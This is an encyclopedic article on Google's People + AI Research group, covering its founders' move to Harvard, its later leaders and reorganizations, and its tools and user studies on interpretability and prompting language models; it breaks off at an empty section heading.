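# Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group after its founders joined Harvard: leadership, staff and research

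## PAIR under its founders and their move to Harvard

People + AI Research, or PAIR, is a group at Google that studies how people understand, use and direct artificial intelligence. Data visualization specialists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg founded it in 2017 with Jess Holbrook, a user experience researcher. The group studies human-AI interaction, usually through interviews, prototypes and user studies. It also works on interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a trained model and why it gives a particular output. In addition, it writes design guides and releases free software.

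Viégas and Wattenberg became professors at Harvard in 2021–2022. They stopped managing PAIR day to day but kept ties with Google, and in May 2026 both still listed Google DeepMind, which builds Google's main AI models, as a second affiliation. Several people led the group in turn after them. By May 2023 Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry were its co-leads, and its research was increasingly focused on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and follow instructions. That month, Dixon and Terry wrote for Google Research that the rapid emergence of generative AI, including the LLMs behind chatbots such as Google's Bard, had changed the group's outlook.

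### Launch and early projects

Wattenberg and Viégas introduced the group on Google's company blog on 10 July 2017 (*PAIR*, 2017). Both were senior staff research scientists on Google Brain, then the company's deep-learning research team. Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas*, a biography from her years as co-lead, places PAIR in Brain as well. The group had 12 full-time staff, according to Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017). Two visiting academics, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT, worked with them, so the group had a Harvard connection four years before its founders moved there.

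The founders divided their research by the people it was meant to serve. Engineers and researchers needed tools and teaching materials for building and understanding machine learning systems. Professionals in other fields, such as doctors, technicians, designers, farmers and musicians, might use AI to help with their work. For everyone else, the founders asked how to make machine learning inclusive and whether good design could open up new uses for it.

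PAIR's first releases were tools for engineers. Facets Overview and Facets Dive, released the day PAIR launched, display the data that a team is about to train a model on. Wattenberg and Viégas reasoned that machine learning engineers have to debug data as well as code. The What-If Tool followed in 2018 and let developers test a trained model. Without writing code, a developer could change one value in a record, such as an applicant's income, and see how the prediction changed.

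In 2018, Been Kim, working with Wattenberg, Viégas and other Google colleagues, devised TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to find out whether a human concept influences a model's output. To test whether "striped" influences the output "zebra", for example, a researcher runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the model. At one internal layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each picture, called its hidden representation. A simple classifier learns to separate the striped pictures from the random ones using only those numbers, which yields a direction that represents stripes. The researcher then takes a set of zebra pictures and counts how often a small step in that direction raises the model's score for "zebra". The founders' Harvard work also uses directions of this kind.

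TensorFlow.js had broader aims and was only partly PAIR's work. In August 2017, Thorat and Smilkov released an earlier library that runs machine learning in a web browser. *Harness the Power of Machine Learning in Your Browser with Deeplearn.js* (Thorat and Smilkov, 2017) tied that library to PAIR's aim of opening the field to people without large computers or specialist training. Packt Hub reported that TensorFlow.js succeeded it in 2018. The paper describing the new library, *TensorFlow.js* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2019), has 20 authors, including both founders and Michael Terry.

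The group's best-known texts are the People + AI Guidebook and the AI Explorables. The Guidebook sets out principles for designers, product managers and engineers whose products use AI. In *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, a Google profile from about 2020, Viégas described how it was used on Google Flights. The service offered alerts about the right time to buy a ticket, but travellers wondered why they should trust them. Designers used the Guidebook in their discussions with engineers, and together they redesigned the feature to show how the fare had changed over recent months. Viégas said people responded very well, but she gave no figures, and the profile is Google's own publicity. The Explorables are interactive articles that explain machine learning ideas to general readers.

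PAIR's work under its founders is the baseline for judging how much its research changed later. TensorFlow.js was a general-purpose library, but most of the other work dealt with models that classify, rank or predict, which people did not control by writing to them in plain English.

### The Harvard appointments

Harvard announced the appointments on 2 November 2020. According to *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Wattenberg would join in fall 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, both as Gordon McKay Professors of Computer Science affiliated with Harvard Business School. Viégas would also be the Sally Starling Seaver Professor at the Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study. Wattenberg did take up a Business School affiliation, as Harvard SEAS's *Martin Wattenberg* lists him as a Chandra Fellow there.

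They explained the move by what a university could offer. Viégas spoke of collaborations in health care, government, biology and law, and of "a whole range of possibilities that don't exist in industry". She also wanted to return to the artistic work they had done earlier in their careers, such as their live map of wind speeds across the United States, which the Museum of Modern Art in New York acquired. Wattenberg said he was drawn to the scientific mystery of how deep learning systems work, and hoped for "really nice collaborations between our work at Harvard and at Google". Neither complained about Google, but their comments appeared in a university welcome notice, which was unlikely to print complaints even if they had any.

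Both founders planned to keep a tie to Google. They would hand over the daily running of PAIR but continue to give it "strategic direction".

### Their roles at Google since 2021

"Departure" is therefore too strong a word for what they planned or for what happened. *Capstone Speakers*, the speaker notes for the IEEE VIS visualization conference in autumn 2021, describes Viégas and Wattenberg as Harvard professors and as principal scientists at Google who co-lead PAIR. The wording is weak evidence, since Viégas was not due at Harvard until the following spring and such biographies are often premature or out of date. Still, it suggests that the handover was gradual, or at least that the founders were still presenting themselves as PAIR's leaders.

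Later biographies describe a smaller role for Wattenberg. His page at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society, calls him "a part-time member of Google DeepMind's PAIR", and *About Me*, on his own site, uses the same words. Both pages are undated, although the Berkman Klein page lists items from as late as February 2026. An earlier version of his home page mentioned his Harvard chair and a part-time position at Google DeepMind, but the current version mentions neither. Since the same edit removed both positions, and *About Me* lists both, the change looks more like a shortened introduction than a sign that he resigned.

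Viégas has described her position differently. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fernanda Viégas* and the Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas*, from Harvard's institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, both describe her as a principal scientist at Google, "where she co-founded" PAIR. Neither biography describes her as a current member of the group or mentions part-time hours.

The most recent dated evidence is a May 2026 paper, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026), which lists both founders' affiliations as Harvard University and Google DeepMind. So both still had a Google post that spring. Wattenberg's was probably the part-time membership of PAIR mentioned in his biographies, but it is unclear what Viégas's involved. The affiliations don't settle whether either of them still has the role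 Harvard announced in 2020, giving PAIR strategic direction.

### The Insight + Interaction Lab

At Harvard the two run the Insight + Interaction Lab, which Harvard SEAS's *Research* lists among the computer science groups focused on human-computer interaction. Much of the lab's work on language models is about what a model represents internally and whether ordinary users could see and change it.

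Some researchers held that LLMs only memorize correlations between words, while others suspected that the models build an internal picture of whatever produces the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied this question in an early paper, *Emergent World Representations*, using the board game Othello, where the "world" is the position of the discs. They trained a small language model to predict a legal next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the untrained network. To rule out memorization, the team trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

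Li and colleagues then looked for the board with probes, small classifiers that try to read a feature off a model's hidden representations. Linear probes, which can only detect features stored as directions, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%, while the same probes on an untrained network stayed above 25%. The trained model therefore held information about the board, but might not have used it. To test this, the team altered the hidden representations until the probe's output showed a changed board, for instance with one disc flipped from white to black. The predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which is good evidence that the model was using its internal board to choose moves.

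Lee and colleagues recount that in 2023 Neel Nanda and collaborators found that linear probes work after all if each disc is labeled as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Lee and colleagues then asked whether the resulting 192 directions (64 squares, each with three possible states) have a common structure. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state, and computes a matrix B from the model's hidden representation. The score for a given square being in a given state is rᵀBf. This probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes, and the team could recover the separate directions from it. Those directions may therefore reflect a more organized structure. However, the evidence comes from one small model of one board game, and Othello has a much neater structure than most things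 people write about.

The lab tried similar methods on a real chatbot. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B internally represents its user's characteristics. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a certain age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to read each attribute from the chatbot's hidden representations. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held back from training, but those conversations were also synthetic, so the figures may overstate how well the method works.

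The same approach can change how the chatbot represents its user. While the chatbot generates its answer, the system adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the hidden representation, which shifts the answer. In one test, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. Across 30 questions for each attribute, the better set of probes produced the intended shift in 93% to 100% of cases, as judged by GPT-4.

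Chen and colleagues built these controls into TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel beside it. The panel shows the chatbot's current estimate of each attribute, with a confidence percentage, and the user can change the estimate and get a new answer. Nineteen people tried it. They appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them expose biased behaviour, and they felt more in control. However, sixteen of them were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so they were not representative of the "everyday users" in PAIR's launch post. TalkTuner still recognizably shares PAIR's 2017 aim, and its method draws partly on the idea behind TCAV, that a direction inside a model can represent a human concept.

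### Joint work with PAIR

Wattenberg had hoped for collaborations between Harvard and Google, and at least two pieces of work from 2023 fit that description. One is *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), an AI Explorable on PAIR's site whose authors include Wattenberg and Lucas Dixon. It explains "grokking", in which a small network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly begins to get new ones right. The team trained a network of 24 neurons to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Once the network had generalized, its weights rose and fell in regular waves. The team had built a tiny solution by hand that places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, and found that the trained network had arrived at the same method. The network never gets past memorizing if the pressure towards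 small weights is too weak, and it learns nothing if the pressure is too strong.

The other is closer to PAIR's interest in design. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) observed that users of older software choose an operation, such as deleting a word, whereas users of modern AI describe the outcome they want and leave the steps to the machine. They argued that an interface must therefore help the user agree with the AI on what to produce (specification alignment), have some say in how the AI produces it (process alignment), and check and understand the result (evaluation alignment). Dixon and Wattenberg are also co-authors.

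A footnote to Wattenberg's name in that paper reads "Work conducted while at Google". Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues note in their papers that both founders did the work at Harvard. The founders seem to have kept their Google and Harvard projects separate, and most of the lab's papers belong to Harvard alone. All ten of the founders' co-authors on the dashboard were at Harvard, and the Othello team of 2022 came from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. *Wattenberg, Martin*, a page in the machine learning research index ML Anthology, lists several of his conference papers from 2025 and 2026 on how models represent concepts, and neither Terry nor Dixon co-wrote any of those. The evidence for continued collaboration thus comes mainly from 2023 and mainly concerns Wattenberg. Viégas did not co-write either joint piece, though Pearce and colleagues thanked her for her help with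 theirs.

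## Who led PAIR after 2021, and where it sat inside Google

Meredith Ringel Morris, a human-computer interaction researcher who had come from Microsoft, directed PAIR after its founders, and Lauren Wilcox co-led it under her for a little over a year. Michael Terry and Lucas Dixon then took over as co-leads, Terry by February 2023 and Dixon by May. Dixon had given up the role by August 2026, and it is unclear who leads PAIR now. Within Google, the group moved from Google Brain to the responsible-AI organization in Google Research, and in 2024 it almost certainly followed that organization's teams to Google DeepMind.

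Google does not appear to have announced these leadership changes at the time. The order of events comes mainly from biographies, a CV and two notes to Google staff. The biographies are more reliable about who held a job than when, because many are undated and people often leave them unchanged long after moving on.

### Morris and Wilcox

At Microsoft Research, Morris had managed research on interaction, accessibility and mixed reality, and had founded Ability, a group that studied technology for disabled people. In a May 2022 interview for IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, she said that she led PAIR and called its research and engineering "a key part of Google's Responsible AI effort". The interview is the firmest evidence for her time in charge, since she was describing the job she held that month. She was also continuing her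 work on accessibility, contributing to projects on how LaMDA, one of Google's early conversational LLMs, might help people with dyslexia and people with the motor neurone disease ALS who rely on devices to communicate.

It is harder to tell when she started. In her CV, Wilcox describes herself as PAIR's co-lead "under Director Meredith R. Morris". Her list of jobs dates her time in the group from August 2021 to November 2022, but a more detailed entry has July 2021 to September 2022. The November date fits better, because Wilcox also writes that she co-led PAIR until one of its teams separated from it in the fourth quarter of 2022. Both starting dates suggest that new leaders were in place by the summer of 2021, before Wattenberg or Viégas was due at Harvard.

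Wilcox was describing her own job and manager, so the IEEE VIS speaker notes from that autumn, which still named the founders as co-leads, were probably out of date. This isn't certain, because she doesn't say when Morris became director, which could have been after Wilcox arrived.

Wilcox had been a tenured professor at Georgia Tech and had worked at Google since 2019, first on AI for health care and then on digital wellbeing. She was new to PAIR's leadership but had already worked with some of its members. In 2019 she co-wrote a study with Terry, Carrie Cai and others on what doctors need to know about an AI assistant before they start working with it.

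### The handover to Dixon and Terry

Morris went from PAIR to Google Brain. Her website still describes her as a principal scientist in Brain and PAIR's former director. It is out of date, since Google Research's *Meredith Ringel Morris* page lists her as director for human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind, "formerly in Google Brain". Neither page is dated, but she must have joined Brain before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. If Wilcox is right that she worked under Morris until late 2022, Morris left PAIR in the six months or so before the merger.

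Douglas Eck, a research director in Brain, may also have led PAIR in the same period. Google described him as "a leader of PAIR" in an undated biography on a press site for an event in New York. The event can be dated from another page on the site, *3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide*, which links to Jeff Dean's recap of the same name, published by Google on 2 November 2022. VentureBeat's *Google announces AI advances in text to video, language translation, more* quotes Eck speaking at the event about image and video generation.

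Eck may have overseen PAIR for a while as Morris was leaving, but PAIR no longer belonged to Brain by then, and the phrase could be left over from the years when it did. Other biographies suggest a looser connection. According to *Doug Eck*, from CIRMMT, a music technology research centre in Montreal, his group at Brain worked on human-computer interaction "in collaboration with the PAIR team". Google Research's *Douglas Eck*, written after he joined Google DeepMind, describes him only as "an advocate for PAIR". He was more likely a senior supporter than the person running the group, and there is no good reason to place him between Morris and her successors.

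Terry was a co-lead by 22 February 2023, when he gave a talk in UC San Diego Design Lab's *Designing Human-AI Systems for Creativity and Beyond* (2023). His title does not prove that Morris had left, since Wilcox had also been a co-lead under a director. The position was clearer by 18 May, when Dixon and Terry signed a Google Research post as PAIR's co-leads, with no director named alongside them. It is not known whether they had taken over at the same time.

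Terry had been an associate professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he and Ed Lank co-founded a human-computer interaction lab, according to his 2024 VL/HCC conference profile. He had worked with PAIR's founders since at least 2019, when he co-authored the TensorFlow.js paper with them. In his San Diego talk, he proposed that designers use LLMs much as they use paper prototypes, to try out an idea with little effort before anyone builds it properly.

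Dixon came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats such as censorship and online abuse. He was its chief scientist and founded its engineering and research teams, according to an earlier version of the Google Research page *Lucas Dixon*. His projects there included Project Shield, which protects websites from attacks meant to knock them offline, and Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. Before joining Google, he worked at the University of Edinburgh on getting computers to do mathematical reasoning. At PAIR he concentrated on visualizing, interpreting and controlling language models, while his co-lead Terry studied how people design and build with them. These were the group's two main research interests.

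Cai was also part of this leadership, and describes herself as a manager in PAIR and its area lead for human-AI interaction. She joined Google in October 2017, a few months after PAIR's launch, and lists the 2018 TCAV paper among her publications. She and Terry thus gave the group some continuity with its founders' time, although the director in the intervening period had come from another company.

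### Moves inside Google

PAIR moved from Google Brain to Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, the Google Research organization that Marian Croak led. The evidence for its place in Google Brain is a biography of PAIR's founders from the software company RStudio. Wilcox's CV lists her work from July 2021 onwards under Croak's organization, and a leadership award from it in 2021. PAIR had therefore probably moved by the end of that year, though Wilcox wrote the CV later and may have used a newer name for an older arrangement.

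On 20 April 2023, in the first of two large reorganizations, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London AI company it had owned since 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, told staff that Google Research would keep responsible AI and other subjects, such as algorithms, privacy, quantum computing and health, and would report to James Manyika. PAIR would presumably have gone to Google DeepMind if it had still been in Brain. Because it had moved, it stayed in Google Research, as Dixon and Terry confirmed four weeks later. Morris, its former director, was now in Google DeepMind.

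A year later, on 18 April 2024, Pichai told staff in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would also move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He argued that this would clarify who was responsible for what and improve the feedback between models and products. He also announced that all the teams that built models would move into Google DeepMind, so responsible-AI researchers left in Google Research would have been in a different division from most of the people whose work they were supposed to influence.

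That was the company's own explanation, and it doesn't show that the arrangement worked. The responsible-AI teams also didn't all end up in the same place. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that such teams "across the business" would move to Google DeepMind, but Pichai referred only to those in Google Research. Google had recently put other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, its central team for that work.

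Pichai did not mention PAIR by name, but three members' later biographies link it to Google DeepMind. The earlier version of Dixon's page, which includes papers from 2024, lists him as a member of Google DeepMind and co-lead of PAIR. Cai also gives both affiliations, as does Wattenberg's Berkman Klein biography. Since PAIR also belonged to the organization whose teams Pichai was moving, there is little doubt that it moved too.

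The biographies do not show exactly when the group moved. Cai's latest news item is from July 2023, nine months before Pichai's note. She probably updated her job title later without adding news, but she or the whole group may have moved early. Michael Madaio worked in another of the responsible-AI teams, but Google Research's undated page *Michael Madaio* still places him in Google Research. He may have stayed behind, or the page may be old.

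### Dixon's new post and the current leadership

By August 2026, the newer version of Lucas Dixon's Google Research page listed him as a director of research at Google DeepMind who had previously co-led PAIR. He now directs research on on-device models, which run on a phone or laptop instead of in a data centre; open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download; and sovereign AI, which usually means systems that a country or organization can run under its own control. He still works on visualizing, interpreting and controlling these systems.

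He had left the role by August 2026, possibly much earlier, since the page gives no date for the change. The older version lists papers from 2024, so he was probably still a co-lead for at least part of that year.

Terry's position is less clear. The 2024 conference profile lists him as co-lead, but his Google Research page lists papers and no job title. He may still lead PAIR, alone or with someone new. No public statement appears to name a successor to Dixon, and Cai's undated page is not enough to show that she took over. The group probably still exists, because Wattenberg's Berkman Klein page still listed him as a member of PAIR in 2026.

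| Period | Leaders | Part of Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to about mid-2021 | Viégas and Wattenberg | Google Brain | RStudio |
| About mid-2021 to late 2022 | Morris as director, Wilcox as co-lead | Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, Google Research | IEEE Signal Processing Society; Wilcox |
| By early 2023 | Terry (by February) and Dixon (by May) | Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, Google Research | UC San Diego Design Lab; Google Research |
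| 2024 | Dixon and Terry | Google DeepMind, probably from April | Google Research; VL/HCC; Pichai |
| By August 2026 | Unclear; Dixon no longer a co-lead | Google DeepMind | Google Research |

### TASC and other staff changes

The biggest known change to PAIR's staff came in late 2022, when Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC) split from PAIR to become a separate team in the same organization. Wilcox, who calls this the team's "graduation", had led TASC since January 2022 while also co-leading PAIR. After the split, she managed only TASC.

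Wilcox describes TASC as a research team of more than 17 people, which seems about right because her April 2023 post for Google Research thanks 15 members by name. She does not say how many of the team had worked in PAIR, and some may have joined TASC later, so the figure does not show how many people PAIR lost. There is no comparable figure for those who stayed in PAIR.

TASC took with it much of the research on how AI affects whole communities. Its members included social scientists and computer scientists. They studied how people in the global south regard AI, and how to detect bias against disabled, queer and non-binary people. Much of this work involved asking these communities what harm a system might do to them. The team also studied the people companies pay to label training data, including what to do when they disagree.

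PAIR kept its design guidance, software tools and research on how individuals use AI. The division was soon visible in the wider organization. Kathy Meier-Hellstern's slides from February 2023, *Responsible AI for Generative Models*, listed human-computer interaction and "sociotechnical research" as separate areas. They put PAIR's Guidebook, its Explorables and one of its tools for examining models under a different heading from the research on communities and culture. The split probably narrowed PAIR's research a few months before Dixon and Terry described the group's growing interest in LLMs, so the new co-leads should not be credited with all of that narrowing.

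The two teams kept working together. Mahima Pushkarna, a senior interaction designer in PAIR, designed Data Cards, which are structured summaries of what a dataset contains and how people should use it (Ted Klimenko, *Mahima Pushkarna is making data easier to understand*, 2022). Andrew Zaldivar, one of her two co-authors on the Data Cards paper, was in TASC by the following April. Both teams included the Data Cards Playbook, a set of exercises for writing these summaries, in their 2023 posts, and PAIR called it a joint effort. Terry, Wilcox and Madaio also co-wrote a 2024 paper on Farsight, a tool intended to make people think about responsible AI while prototyping an application.

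Wilcox had already left Google when it moved the responsible-AI teams to Google DeepMind. She had joined eBay seven months earlier, in September 2023, to lead its Office of Responsible AI.

Jess Holbrook, PAIR's third founder, has also left the group. He told Kursat, in *AI as a Senior Hire, Not an Intern*, that he had run it "for a few years". His account suggests that the other two founders shared the daily management of PAIR in its early years more than their biographies imply. He later ran a responsible-AI user experience team at Google, then spent a year at Meta. By March 2026 he was head of user experience research at Microsoft AI, according to University of Washington's *UX Speaker Series* (2026). He did not say when he left PAIR or Google.

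Minsuk Kahng, who builds visual tools for interpreting machine learning systems, was an assistant professor at Oregon State University before he joined PAIR as a research scientist, according to Google Research's *Minsuk Kahng*.

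## User studies and tools for working with language models

By March 2021, almost two years before Terry was first documented as co-lead, PAIR researchers were studying how people write instructions for LLMs. They began with tools for people who could not train a model themselves, and one of those tools became a product that Google still develops. They later studied how people design with LLMs, correct them and specify what they want. Most of these later studies had between 12 and 20 participants.

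In their May 2023 post for Google Research, Dixon and Terry gave that year's theme as "changing the way people think about what THEY can do with AI". Many of PAIR's earlier tools helped people inspect models that engineers had built, while the new theme concerned what people could make for themselves. Much of the newer work in the post fits this theme, including a study of prolific users of image generators, some of whom read architecture blogs to find words that would give their pictures a distinctive style. Dixon and Terry also listed work that continued PAIR's existing research, including the Data Cards Playbook, new Explorables on overconfident and biased models, and a tool for finding biases in datasets.

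### From PromptMaker to Google AI Studio

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to get it to do a task. Suppose a designer wants a feature that describes what people might like about a film. The traditional way to build it is to collect a large set of examples and train a model on them, which can be very expensive. Dixon (2025) recalls in *Building with sequence models*, a set of summer school slides, that building Perspective API took two million comments with ten annotations each, a year of development and machine learning experts.

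With an LLM, the designer can write two examples instead. In Dixon's version, the first pairs the title *Fifth Element* with phrases such as "quirky upbeat action", and the second does the same for *Seven Samurai*. The prompt ends with a blank for a new title, followed by the word "summary". An LLM continues text, so it tends to follow the pattern. For *The Godfather*, Dixon shows the output "a dark and violent story of family and power". The designer doesn't need to train a new model and can change the feature by editing the examples.

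PromptMaker let people build prompts from examples without writing code (Jiang, Olson and colleagues, 2022). The user entered examples in rows, and the tool joined them into a single prompt. The user then typed a test input, pressed "Run" and compared several outputs, using a slider to control how random they were. The tool ran on a version of LaMDA with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

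The PromptMaker study drew on the experience of 11 Google staff. Three were engineers who attended a workshop in March 2021. The other eight, mostly designers, used PromptMaker in a three-week sprint that August and produced eight prototypes, including one that wrote reading comprehension questions. They liked being able to try an idea without first finding a machine learning engineer. One had sketched something in 20 minutes, and another estimated that the work went "maybe four times as fast". Dixon and Terry later wrote that MakerSuite, PromptMaker's successor, cut prototyping time "from months to minutes". The PromptMaker study relied on interviews and had no comparison group, so it is reasonable evidence that these people found prototyping easier, but not that it was four times as fast or took minutes instead of months.

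It describes the problems in more detail. One participant got good results from a prompt beginning "The sentence that uses the word", but not from "Use the word" with the same word. Beginners addressed the model as they would a colleague, but they needed to imagine how the text they wanted might appear on the internet. Another participant used descriptions of Seattle as examples and couldn't get the model to stop writing about Seattle. Outputs also varied from run to run, so people struggled to tell whether an edit to the prompt had helped.

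Developers now train models to follow instructions, which has probably made the wording problem less severe, but Dixon's 2025 slides still describe the effects of punctuation, spacing and the order of examples as unpredictable. Jiang and colleagues also warned against reading too much into a prototype, because a prompt that works on a few inputs may fail in real use, and a specially trained model might succeed with an idea that didn't work as a prompt.

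Google announced MakerSuite on 14 March 2023 and at first offered it only to selected developers (Huffman and Woodward, 2023, *PaLM API & MakerSuite*). Users could refine a prompt, generate artificial examples, adapt a model to their own task and export the result as code. Cai dates its launch to Google's I/O conference that May. Google combined MakerSuite with PAIR's older design advice in an exercise for developers, *Learn to prototype Responsible AI with the PAIR Guidebook and MakerSuite*.

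Dixon and Terry wrote that MakerSuite built on PromptMaker, but said only that PAIR had "contributed" to MakerSuite. A January 2024 Google Research post credits the tool to joint work by PAIR, Google's Labs team and the Responsible AI User Experience team. The division between PAIR and the user experience team was not sharp. Aaron Donsbach and Alejandra Molina, who signed the PromptMaker paper as members of PAIR, were on the user experience team by January 2024.

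The January 2024 post calls Google AI Studio "an evolution of MakerSuite", and 9to5Google's *Gemini now live for developers with free access via Google AI Studio* (2023) gives MakerSuite as its previous name. In September 2024 Google added a mode to AI Studio for comparing responses across models and prompts. PromptMaker's users had wanted something similar three years earlier, though their request may not have influenced Google's decision.

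AI Studio now belongs to Logan Kilpatrick's product team at Google DeepMind. At I/O 2026, Google announced support for building Android apps in AI Studio. Dixon still included it among PAIR's tools in July 2025, but PAIR may no longer have been helping to build it by then.

### Longer tasks and working mock-ups

Some tasks were too complicated for a single prompt. In *AI Chains* (2021), Wu, Terry and Cai divided such tasks into steps, each with its own prompt, and fed the output of one step into the next. Their main example started with blunt notes on someone's presentation. The first step picked out each problem, the second suggested ways to fix it, and the third combined the problems and suggestions into a friendly paragraph. Users could edit the results between steps.

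Twenty people at a large software company, none of them machine learning specialists, tried the method. Each did either this task or another, making French flashcards for a trip to Paris, once with a chain and once with an ordinary text box. Both systems used the same LaMDA model. Two raters who did not know which system had produced which result preferred the chain's in 85% and 80% of pairs. Participants rated their control over the model at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 without it. In the text box, 51% of their runs repeated the previous one unchanged, compared with 36% in the chain.

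The blind comparison is the best evidence here, since participants knew which system they were using when they gave their own ratings. However, the researchers had designed the chains, so the better results partly reflect their skill at dividing up the tasks. But 11 of the 20 participants managed to change a chain's structure and run the new version. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a follow-up tool that lets people assemble chains visually.

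PromptMaker's users had also wanted to connect prompts to their design software. After an exploratory study with five designers, PAIR built PromptInfuser, a plugin for the design program Figma. A designer could link a search box in a mock-up to the blank in a prompt, and the model's answer to text boxes elsewhere on the screen. Pressing a button in the mock-up then ran the prompt.

Petridis, Terry and Cai (2023) tested the *PromptInfuser* plugin with 14 professional designers. Each spent half an hour with the plugin and half an hour with Figma and a separate prompt editor, making a holiday search app in one session and a recipe search app in the other. Thirteen preferred PromptInfuser. The designers rated it 6.21 out of 7 for producing prototypes that communicate an idea, against 4.64 for the separate tools. It also scored significantly better on four of the other seven measures, including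 efficiency and anticipating technical problems. The two setups did not differ significantly in mental effort, in judging whether an idea was feasible or in anticipating unusual inputs.

Fourteen people are enough to detect a preference this strong and to see how a tool changes someone's work. One designer's prompt often produced three or four recipes when the screen had room for two. The designer noticed because the layout broke, and said that in a separate editor they would have ignored the extra recipes and copied the ones they needed.

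The study can't show how common the preference is among designers, because all 14 participants worked at one large technology company and had written prompts before. Even in a random sample of that size, 13 out of 14 preferring the plugin would be compatible with only two-thirds of all designers preferring it. The lack of a significant difference on three measures is also weak evidence that there was none, particularly for unusual inputs, where the result narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The questionnaire asked what designers felt they could produce, which is easier to improve than the prototypes themselves.

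A later tool, MobileMaker, let people test and revise prototypes on phones in everyday settings. In a 2024 study with 16 participants, it helped them discover inputs that the designers might not have expected. Being able to revise the prototype made testers feel more involved, but it may also have limited their feedback to changes that the tool could make.

### Telling a model what you want

People often know that a chatbot's answer is wrong without knowing what instruction would fix it. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool to help with this. At each turn of a conversation, the chatbot offers three possible replies. The user can praise, criticize or rewrite a reply, and the tool turns that feedback into a general principle and adds it to the chatbot's prompt. If someone shortened a rambling answer, for example, the principle might be to keep answers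 brief.

The team asked 14 people to compare the full tool with a version in which users wrote the principles themselves. Both versions used written principles, so the comparison tested the tool's help with writing them. According to the abstract on Terry's Google Research page, participants found it easier and less mentally demanding to turn their feedback into principles with the full tool, and felt that the principles guided the chatbot better. Their impressions are good evidence about the effort involved, but much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot behaved better.

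Software developers need another kind of control, because a program that expects a date or a list may fail if the model replies with a chatty paragraph. For *"We Need Structured Output"* (2024), Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues, including Terry and Cai, surveyed 51 experienced industry professionals and collected 134 situations where they wanted to constrain a model's output. The constraints concerned format, length, style and meaning, and included a requirement that the model not make things up.

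The survey shows a range of needs, but a survey of 51 people can't establish how common each one is among developers generally. Google also added related features to its products, though there is no evidence that the survey prompted them. According to Google's changelog, developers gained an option in April 2024 to request responses in JSON, a standard data format, and in August one Gemini model began to accept a detailed specification of the structure.

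Gensors extended the approach to cameras. A parent might ask for an alert if a toddler is "getting into mischief", but that phrase doesn't specify what counts as mischief. The system helps the user divide the request into separate criteria and test each one, and it suggests criteria and test situations the user may not have considered. In a study with 12 participants, people reported more control and a better understanding of their sensors, and the suggested criteria revealed things they had overlooked. The study doesn't show how reliably such a sensor would work in a home over several months.

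In another 12-person study, people who used communication devices for speech difficulties tested phrases that a language model suggested as they wrote. Participants thought the suggestions could save them time and effort, but wanted the phrases to sound like them. The sample was no larger than the one for Gensors, but it consisted of people who would rely on such a system, so the findings are stronger evidence of what its users need.

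### Experiments with groups

Most of these tools were for one person working with one model, but PAIR researchers also became interested in groups. Cai co-wrote *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 characters run by a language model lived in a small simulated town. According to the abstract on Google Research's *Carrie Jun Cai* page, a user specified only that one character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, the characters passed on invitations, asked each other on dates and arranged to arrive together.

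*Deliberate Lab* (Qian and Tsai, 2025) describes a free, open-source platform of the same name for studying groups of people and AI agents in real time. Researchers can set up a discussion, add human or AI participants, intervene while it is running, or have a language model mediate. Qian and Tsai built the platform because few existing ones could run live group studies on a large scale, and researchers usually had to write software for each experiment.

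Both give their affiliation as Google DeepMind without mentioning PAIR, but the platform's code is in PAIR's public repository, and Dixon listed the platform among PAIR's tools in July 2025. Tsai had also worked on MobileMaker with Terry and Cai. Researchers can use the platform to study how an AI participant changes a group's decision, which they can't learn from studies of individual designers.

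### When the turn began

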